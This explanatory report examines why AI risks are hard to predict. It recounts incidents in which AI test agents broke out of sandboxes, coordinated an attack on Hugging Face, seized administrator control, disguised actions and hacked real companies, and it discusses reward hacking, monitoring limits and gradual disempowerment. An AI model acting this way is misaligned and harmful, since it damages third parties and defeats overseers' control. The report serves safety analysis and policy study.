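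METR's account has limits. A small share of the agents' activity was missing from its data, and there was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its own actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the redactions it describes.

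Several people and organisations had foreseen this type of failure. OpenAI describes reward hacking, where a model earns a good score in a way its designers did not intend, as a common problem in training and testing. METR's June progress report had listed cases of agents breaking out of sandboxes, the sealed environments where developers test them. But apparently nobody had predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to attack another company over a scoring rule. Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack a major warning shot in her account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

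How much does it matter that nobody predicted the event itself? Probably less than it seems, because OpenAI had several chances to stop it:

- In May, agents in training runs left one another notes in the same service, and around 26 May an internal team noticed.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The company made repairs and resumed testing two days later.

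OpenAI concedes in its account that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The leaders handling incidents did not know how significant the message board was. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own test four days later. A company that had taken this general type of failure seriously could have isolated its agents properly and stopped the run in June, even without knowing which business they would attack.

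### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had broken into real organisations in three cases among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic added a fourth case in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

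All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside firm. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises, so Claude could reach the internet.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
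| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Kept reasoning that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Misread the evidence for most of the run, then stopped |

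These cases were less alarming than OpenAI's in some ways. Each run involved a single agent that reached the internet through an open connection, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything. But Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in the July account, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. By September, the company thought Claude had been biased towards believing this and reckless in pursuing its task. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

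They also reran the internal research model, which had stopped the attack in the July account. That had been the most encouraging part of the account, but in most of the reruns the model continued the attack.

Misconfiguration can't explain everything either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions in that test too.

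Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, although earlier models had shown milder forms of it. The three incidents disclosed in July involved only six runs out of 141,006 because the situation that led to them was rare. When Anthropic built a replica of the Mythos 5 exercise, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and running its existing tests a hundred times more often would not have made up for that.

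In the same replica, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about what this apparent improvement implies for the real world, because both models took the actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

### METR's review of the risk report

It is hardest to infer from tests that a model would not do serious harm of its own accord. Anthropic tried to do this in its August risk report, which covers the period up to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misbehaviour in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Its argument rests partly on the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that monitoring would probably limit the damage from many kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that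 models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

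This review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. If the models are safe mostly because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the reassurance weakens as models improve. It also depends on testers measuring abilities accurately, which takes good elicitation and tasks that still challenge the models. Tests of a model's intentions cannot yet replace tests of its abilities. Cotra (2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on various tests of good behaviour, but she finds it hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

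### What tests have caught

Testing has still found real dangers in time for companies to act on them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), who campaign against building more powerful AI, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that by March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon" the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. The phrase fairly describes how little anyone had planned for this ability, but Anthropic discovered it early enough to restrict the release and let selected organisations secure their software first.

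Tests have also influenced precautions against biological weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October that the company has very strong biological safeguards partly because of concerning results in uplift trials, which measure how much a model's help improves people's performance. He was defending Anthropic's record against a critic, and he listed the safeguards among the measures that had cost the company commercially. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply.

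Positive results like these are much easier to interpret than negative ones. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer, it clearly has that ability, whether or not the testers got its best effort. A failure is reassuring only if the testers chose the right danger, built a task that works, got the most out of the model and matched the conditions of real use. Companies can allow for this by adding precautions whenever their tests cannot rule out a danger, as several did with biological weapons in 2025, but they will sometimes restrict a harmless model as a result.

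A precaution also works only where it is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic introduced its biological filters in May 2025 but did not run them on contractors' conversations until April 2026.

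## Why effects on society are hard to foresee

Even if a developer knew everything its new model could do, it would not know what would happen when millions of people, firms and governments used it and responded to one another. No test of the model can measure that, because the outcome depends mostly on factors outside the model.

### Harm without a fault or a villain

After an accident, people usually look for the machine that failed or the person who misused it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this covers only the last step in a causal chain. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning how a technology changes people's options and the pressures on them. These changes can lead to harm even if the technology works as designed and nobody wants the result. This is called structural risk, and the cover-letter tool that made applications less informative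 is a mild example.

Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The timetables interlocked, so generals had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On a prominent but disputed reading, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though most governments thought they were defending themselves. In their AI example, if AI made it easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a state might fear losing its nuclear weapons in a first strike and escalate early in a crisis, leading to a war that might not itself involve AI.

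One way to recognise a structural risk is to check whether the danger would be about as large if any one person had behaved differently. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone it had detected early enough to brake, though commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. More careful engineers might have prevented this crash, but they would have faced the same pressures.

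Sometimes no engineer is to blame for the harm. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage.

### Five guesses in a row

Critch and Russell also tell a fictional story, the "production web", that follows a new ability all the way to a harm:

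1. **Ability.** Software companies start selling assistants that recommend more profitable business decisions.
2. **Adoption.** Managers let the software do more and more of their own work.
3. **Imitation.** Companies that keep people in charge cannot match their rivals' prices, so they automate or close.
4. **Institutional response.** Auditors try to follow what the automated companies are doing but find few records that a person can read.
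5. **Harm.** The companies trade mostly with one another, need people less and less, and use up farmland and drinking water.

For a long time nearly everyone in the story gains, because products get cheaper and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs.

An analyst estimating something less extreme, such as how many people in an industry will lose their jobs to AI, has to guess at the same five stages. Suppose the analyst multiplies five numbers to get an estimate of 10,000 people, and each number could be too high or too low by a factor of two. If all five are off by that much in the same direction, the estimate is off by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. The true figure could be as low as about 300 or as high as 320,000.

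It would usually be closer than that, because some of the errors cancel. If each number is either twice too high or twice too low, with equal probability and independently of the others, the chances are:

| Size of the final error | Chance |
|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 62.5% |
| Factor of 8 | 31% |
| Factor of 32 | 6% |

Real errors are probably not independent, though. If the software turns out better than expected, companies will probably also adopt it faster and rivals will copy them sooner. Institutions may counteract this, since a bigger shock tends to provoke a stronger response. Imitation may be especially hard to estimate, and it matters a great deal because Saeri and colleagues' expert panel gave competitive dynamics the same average severity as dangerous capabilities, 3.49 out of 5.

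The calculation also depends on the analyst having identified the right stages. Engineers can usually do this for a nuclear reactor. They break an accident down into the failures that could cause it, estimate a probability for each and combine the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method transfers badly to AI because it requires people to specify in advance how a system can fail, which they can't do for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. The European Union's code of practice asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts don't agree on what that is. The paper concentrates on attacks and loss of control and doesn't cover job losses.

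### Forecasts that change behaviour

Unlike storms, people react to forecasts about themselves, so a forecast can cause or prevent what it predicts. For example, if customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) applies this old example to beliefs about AI.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested 50 agents that all ran on the same small GPT model. Each agent chose between two identical roads every round. A road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone used it, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. When the agents were told which road had been less crowded in the previous round, they averaged 64 minutes.

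The researchers then added one sentence, warning that many drivers would see the same tip and switch, so the quieter road might fill up. This warning led about 96% of the agents to crowd onto one road, leaving the quieter one nearly empty, and the average journey rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent that switched alone would have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26, but very few switched, even after 100 rounds.

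Groups of 20 people who received the same warning stayed close to an even split. In groups of 15 agents and five people, travel time averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 for the people. The effect of the warning also depended on how many agents received it. In groups of 20 agents, the average fell from 71 minutes to 65 when five were warned and the rest saw only travel times, but rose to 95 when all 20 were warned.

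This is a toy problem, and the effect depends on the details. Models from Anthropic and Google shifted in the same direction without getting stuck on one road. The GPT model did the same when it was allowed to reason first. Still, it would have been hard to guess from the sentence alone that it would help when a quarter of the agents read it and do harm when all of them did.

### Gradual disempowerment

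An extreme form of structural risk is that humanity could permanently lose control of its future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power and each one did what its user asked.

Their argument starts from the question of why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems cannot run without people, which Kulveit and colleagues think is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen the alternative. AI that does people's work better and more cheaply would weaken both:

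- **Economy.** Companies need workers, and wages let those workers buy what companies make. If AI does the work, most people lose their main source of income, and companies have less reason to produce what they need.
- **State.** Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue can already afford to listen less to their citizens, and a state that lived on AI profits and had automated police could go further.
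- **Culture.** An ideology that ruined its followers used to decline with them. If AI systems can spread it, it no longer needs healthy believers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct one another. For example, the state could tax AI companies and support everyone who has lost their wages, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from automation would also have the money and the motive to influence law and public opinion. Any company or country that held back would lose ground to those that didn't.

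The most detailed objection comes from *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. People who lose their wages can still own shares and land, and if AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. On this view, the likely result is extreme inequality, with a small group of people still in charge. The leaders of a few states and companies seem unlikely to compete until they lose power themselves, particularly if they have truthful AI advisers to warn them. The notes estimate that everyone losing power, even though AI systems reliably do what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They add that a slow problem leaves time to respond.

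This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power. But it is much less reassuring for people who own very little, and it relies on the state continuing to protect property, which the original argument gives reason to doubt.

Jedlička objects that in these scenarios every feedback loop makes things worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise and fight back, and thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before it arrives. If he is right, the smooth decline Kulveit and colleagues describe is less likely, but the future is even harder to predict.

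Researchers can check part of the argument as events unfold. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

### Surprises in small groups of agents

Researchers can't experiment on a whole society, but they can observe how small groups of AI agents behave. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents couldn't meet both goals and had to decide how much money to spend on saving lives.

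In the basic team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. This pattern did not hold on a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Testing a single agent, or testing a team on a different task, would not have predicted these results.

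Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it once they noticed. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker for the recommender. Reviewing one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change anyone's code, and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, and another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour.

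Those agents at least shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave agents different users who wanted the same limited resource. Across 77 scenarios, they compared one agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could communicate. These are three of the results for Claude Opus 5:

| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
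|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Share of best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

The reasons differed by setting. In the computing budget setting, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In a fourth setting, where agents placed group orders and bookings, the agent that completed the order had nearly always been sent the key request, but had that request in view when completing the order only 47% to 67% of the time.

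The effect of communication was just as hard to predict. Opus 5 teams that could not send messages achieved only 7% of the best possible value with the computing budget, but in the clinic they did better than teams that could (81% against about 70%). Remedies didn't transfer well either. Adding a team leader helped with the computing budget, but letting only a leader complete group orders worked no better than rerunning the failed orders. A software check that made agents read their messages first did help, fixing 73% of Opus 5's failures.

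These simulations leave out much of what holds real groups together, such as reputation and contracts. They also give some grounds for optimism, because the researchers found a remedy for most of the failures once they had seen them. But the researchers could see the whole group and change its rules. Paliskara and colleagues point out that when strangers' agents happen to share a workspace, there may be nobody who can do that.

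### Effects that have already begun

AI's effects on society are often hard to identify even after they have happened. Suppose a few years after AI chatbots become common, a country has fewer office jobs than its earlier trend would predict. AI may be the cause, but so may higher interest rates, or companies cutting back after hiring too many people. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

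If the jobs are missing because companies hired fewer people, the cause is even harder to establish. A layoff happens on a specific date and the company usually gives a reason, but there is no date or stated reason for a job that a company never advertises.

Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing similar groups with and without the technology, but a result from one setting may not hold in another. An AI tutor might help pupils whose teacher decides when they use it, but hold back those who let it do their homework. A test of how well the tutor explains algebra would not show which will happen. The five-stage calculation allowed for large errors in the size of an effect, but a forecaster could easily get the direction of the tutor's effect wrong, as with the traffic warning.

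Kulveit and colleagues worry about slower changes, and they point out that researchers lack an agreed outside standard for judging how well many of these systems serve people.

### The case for resilience over prediction

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. This view supports a calmer conclusion than many safety researchers draw. If organisations take years to rearrange their work around a new ability, a sudden jump in what models can do need not cause an equally sudden jump in harm.

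On this view, it makes sense to rely less on prediction and invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Resilience is attractive because people can build much of it without knowing exactly what will go wrong. A hospital that can work from paper records is better prepared for a cyberattack, a software error or a power cut.

A survey of 4,260 AI researchers gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal technology". Only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) concludes that researchers tend to see AI that way. But the answers were so varied that even the most common worry, malicious use, reached only 11%, and a person's biggest worry is weak evidence of how likely they think the other risks are. The survey also dates from summer 2024, before agents could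 do most of what they do now.

The five-stage chain is a better test of the argument. The argument holds up fairly well at the adoption stage, because people can have a tool and barely use it. Slow adoption also gives institutions time to notice problems. Resilience helps however wrong the earlier guesses were. If resilience halves the final harm, the range of 300 to 320,000 lost jobs becomes 150 to 160,000, so every outcome is better even though the uncertainty is proportionally as wide as before.

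The argument is weaker at the imitation stage, because an organisation that would take ten years to change at its own pace may do it in two if competitors are taking its customers. Some harms also barely depend on adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need any other organisation to change how it worked, and the flash crash ended before any institution could have reformed.

Resilience is also much less useful against harms that nobody can undo. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the institutions meant to help society recover would gradually stop serving people, possibly while the economy was growing and most people felt better off. Reforms might help, but they would have to come while the institutions still depended on the public.

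## How uncertainty about a danger weakens cooperation

Anyone who wants to prevent harm from AI has to act while the evidence is still poor. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described this difficulty in 1980, and it is known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it fairly easily, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Once they know enough, change has become slow and expensive.

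Change gets harder partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on the UCLA Law Review's site, points to the groups that form around a technology and want it to continue. With AI, these would include investors and companies that have rebuilt their work around a model. Early choices also tend to last, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the early internet as an example.

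Collingridge thought control was still possible. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that researchers often cite his dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his argument, including his remedies. Collingridge advised societies to keep several technical options open, prefer decisions they can correct, and rely on many small units rather than a few very large ones. AI has developed in almost the opposite way. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models now support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can affect all these uses, and fixing it after release disrupts everyone who depends on the model.

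AI policymakers face a version of the same problem, called the evidence dilemma, and the speed of AI progress makes it worse. Models improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft and put into effect. But acting early can also go wrong. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, and Bengio and colleagues warn that these rules may become less effective now that models also improve by using more computing when they answer.

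### The price of waiting

A small example shows when it makes sense to wait. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. A real danger costs 30 if it strikes before anyone has acted. Never acting therefore costs 3 on average, while acting now costs 1.

The third option is to wait a year, learn whether the danger is real, and pay for the precaution only if it is. But a real danger could strike during that year. If the chance of that is 50%, the expected cost of waiting is 10% × (50% × 30 + 50% × 1), or 1.55, so acting now is better. If the chance is 20%, the expected cost falls to 0.68, so waiting is better. The two options have the same expected cost when the chance is about 31%.

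Whether to act this year therefore depends heavily on how fast AI is moving. If the danger approaches twice as fast, a 20% chance that it strikes within a year becomes 36%, and the loss from waiting rises from 0.68 to 1.14. Two people who agree about how likely the danger is and how bad it would be could still disagree about whether to act this year, because they disagree about how fast it is approaching.

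The example is also generous to waiting in two ways:

- It assumes that the precaution will cost the same next year. Collingridge would expect it to cost more. At a price of 5, waiting costs as much as acting now even when the chance of the danger striking is only 20%.
- It assumes that the year reveals the truth. If it reveals nothing and the decision-maker then takes the precaution anyway, waiting costs 1.58 in the 20% case. Since tests miss things and AI's social effects are hard to identify even afterwards, a year may well teach less than people hope.

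Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) show in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* that uncertainty can be a reason to act, though people often treat it as a reason to hold back. If damage grows faster than its cause, more uncertainty means more expected damage. Suppose damage equals the square of the temperature rise. A rise known to be 3 degrees does 9 units of damage, but an even chance of 2 or 4 degrees does 10 on average.

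When a danger is uncertain, a single decision-maker who bears all the consequences may have good reason to do more about it, but groups tend to do less.

### Ten players and a shared loss

The clearest evidence comes from economics experiments about climate change. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students in Germany play a game in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a danger point, everyone lost €15 from a separate €20 that they could not spend. Before choosing, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

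Some groups knew that the danger point was 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the players knew the size of the loss.

| What the players did not know | Average chips in the pool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 156 | 10 of 10 avoided it |
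| Danger point (100 to 200) | 77 | 9 of 10 were certain to suffer it, and one had a 7% chance of escape |
| Both | 80 | 7 of 10 were certain to suffer it, and three had a 9% to 20% chance of escape |

Uncertainty about how bad the loss would be did not reduce cooperation among the players, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the danger point was. Pledges also became less reliable. When the players knew the danger point, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. When they did not, they pledged slightly more on average, but about four in five gave less than they had pledged.

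The rules of the game explain why. These are one player's average earnings in euros, where a fair share is 15 chips if the danger point is known and 20 if it is not:

| Danger point | Everyone gives a fair share | This player gives nothing, the other nine give a fair share | Nobody gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 32.50 | 22.75 | 16 |
| Between 100 and 200 | 30 | 37 | 16 |

When players know the danger point, each player's contribution is decisive. If the other nine give 15 chips each, the last 15 make the difference between safety and a €15 loss, so a player who holds back ends up worse off. This is an assurance game. The economist Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement".

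When the danger point is uncertain, no single chip is decisive. An extra chip costs its buyer €1 but is worth only €0.20 to them: €0.15 from lowering the chance of disaster by one percentage point, and the €0.05 that every chip pays. The group gains €2 from the same chip, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which each player would like the others to buy the chips.

### How much uncertainty is too much

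If this explanation is right, cooperation should return once the range of possible danger points is narrow enough that an extra chip is worth more than €1 to its buyer. With these payoffs, that means a range narrower than about 16 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this with 500 students, again in groups of ten with a loss of €15 each.

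| Danger point | Value of an extra €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Up to €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 game had at least a 30% chance of escape. In the 140-to-160 game every group suffered the loss, although the range was only ten chips wider. (The results in the top and bottom rows match those of 2012, so they may come from the same groups rather than from a repeat of the experiment.)

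Real warnings usually arrive after people have settled into habits. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute over ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the danger point, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. When the players knew that the danger point was $120, 9 of 10 groups reached it. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, 3 of 10 groups raised $120.

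Other groups began with the same wide range and got an unexpected warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 made little difference, and 4 of 10 groups reached $120. When the warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132, players gave clearly more and 7 of 10 groups reached $120, though with so few groups the difference in success could be chance. Only two of these ten groups raised the $132, or $22 per player, that would have made them completely safe.

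The uncertain groups still raised $101 on average, so cooperation weakened but did not collapse. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people cooperated more with an uncertain danger point than with none. A vague warning about AI may therefore be better than no warning. But a scientifically sound test that only moderately narrows down where the danger lies may do little to improve cooperation.

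### From students to companies and states

The players were students with only the price of a meal at stake, so the numbers do not apply to AI. The logic might still apply, but the two situations differ in several important ways.

The much larger stakes of advanced AI should make cooperation easier, but less so when people doubt that the danger exists. A catastrophe would cost an AI company far more than a few months' delay. In the 2014 game, a loss ten times as big would have raised the tolerable range from about 16 chips to 158, so even a danger point between 100 and 200 should have left the players with an assurance game. But the students all knew that a danger point existed, while many people in AI companies and governments doubt that there is one. If the students had thought there was only a 10% chance of one, a €15 loss would have counted as €1.50, and a fair share costing €6 would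 not have been worth paying even if they had known exactly where the danger point would be. A company's loss is also limited to what it has, however much everyone else loses.

There are also fewer players. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives the example of large emitters such as China and the United States. If avoiding a danger point requires both to act, each has a reason to do so once it is confident that enough others will. A few companies or two governments could be in the same position with AI.

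However, restraint in AI may not add up the way chips or emission cuts do. If one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, others can't make up for it by being more careful. One company's restraint then prevents the disaster only if everyone else also holds back, so a company that believes one rival will go ahead regardless has little reason to stop.

The students also stood to gain only the money they kept, and they knew the odds. An AI company that takes one more step may win customers, while the added danger from that step is small and hard to estimate. Cooperation in these games suffers most when players do not know how likely each possible danger point is, which is closer to the situation with AI.

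Unlike the students, companies and governments can change the rules. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this, for example through trade restrictions on countries that stay outside a treaty.

### When not knowing helps

Some economists and political theorists have argued that uncertainty makes agreement easier. If people do not know who will gain or lose from a rule, they have to judge it by how it treats everyone. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this the veil of uncertainty in 1985.

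Suppose three AI companies consider a safety measure that would cost each of them $2 million and save one of them $9 million. If nobody knows which company will benefit, each expects to save $3 million on average for a cost of $2 million, so all three agree to the measure. If they know which one will benefit, the other two refuse because they would only lose money.

Formal models give limited support to the idea that uncertainty can help countries cooperate. In *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, Kolstad found that uncertainty about costs and benefits made a voluntary agreement between states easier in a simple model. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) extended an earlier three-country model to any number of countries. Countries that did not know their own share of the benefits formed a coalition of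 three. When there were four or more countries and all knew their shares, only two cooperated.

A coalition of three is still small if there are twenty countries. The advantage also disappeared when the unknown was the total benefit rather than who would get it. In that case the coalition had three members with or without the information, and countries were better off having it. Payments between countries could even reverse the result. With at least ten countries, knowledge combined with suitable payments gave the best outcome. In the example of the three companies, the one that saves 9 could pay the other two 3 each and still be better off.

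This argument is compatible with the experiments because not knowing who will benefit can help people agree, even if not knowing where the danger lies tempts them to do too little. AI involves both kinds of uncertainty. Companies and states might therefore find it easier to agree on how to share the gains from AI, or on limits for whoever leads, before they know who that will be. This may already be getting harder, since a company with the best model and the most computing power has a fair idea of where it stands. Better testing could add to the difficulty, because results that show how close a model is to a danger can also show rivals who is ahead.

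### If-then commitments

Companies and governments could agree on an artificial danger point instead of waiting for the real one to become clear. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution once a stated warning sign appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The warning sign, or tripwire, is a model that could give a determined person without deep expertise a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of building and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.

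A developer whose model reaches the tripwire must make sure that users cannot get this help from it and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. If the developer cannot do both, it must not release or even store the model. In practice, this probably means pausing development when a model gets close to the tripwire. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) goes on to propose six capabilities that might deserve advance commitments.

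Such a promise is attractive because people do not have to agree on when the danger will come. Those who think it is near expect the precautions to start soon, while those who think it is decades away expect to pay for little more than tests. In the waiting example, a promise that always worked would cost 1 only in the 10% of cases where the danger is real, or 0.1 on average, compared with 1 for acting now.

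That figure assumes the tests always catch the sign in time. If they miss a real danger 20% of the time and each miss leads to disaster, the average cost is 0.68, the same as for waiting with a 20% risk. If they miss it half the time, the cost is 1.55. So an if-then commitment is better than acting now only if the tests catch a real danger at least 69% of the time, even before counting the cost of testing.

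According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, testers will probably never be able to rule out completely that a model has a tripwire capability. It recommends a buffer, so that the precautions start when a model seems to be getting close to one. If a buffer cut missed dangers from 20% to 5% but also triggered the precautions in 30% of harmless cases, the average loss would fall from 0.68 to about 0.52, so a fair number of false alarms can be worth accepting. But a buffer does not help with dangers nobody has thought of, and the primer says if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

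People can also dispute whether a sign has appeared. The ideal test of the weapons tripwire would have novices try to make and release a weapon. That can't be done safely, so testers have to use harmless substitutes or exam questions, and a company that wants to release its model can argue that the results are weak evidence. Developers also need measures against cheating, since a model might pass by remembering similar questions from its training data, and these measures make the problem worse.

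A third way to fail is to redefine the warning sign once it appears. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise made in 2020 to pause if AI deceived people, broke out of containment in a toy example or showed some ability to act as an agent. Models have since done or nearly done all of these things, so the post concludes that companies should pause. The post fairly warns that people get used to danger signs, but nobody made that promise in 2020. "Some ability to act as an agent" would also have been a poor trigger for a pause, because it covers software that books meetings.

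Some revision of thresholds is reasonable, because people learn. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary and recommend building in ways to update them. But a company that can change its own threshold after seeing its test results can present a broken promise as an improvement. Requiring an outside body to approve changes in advance would make this much harder.

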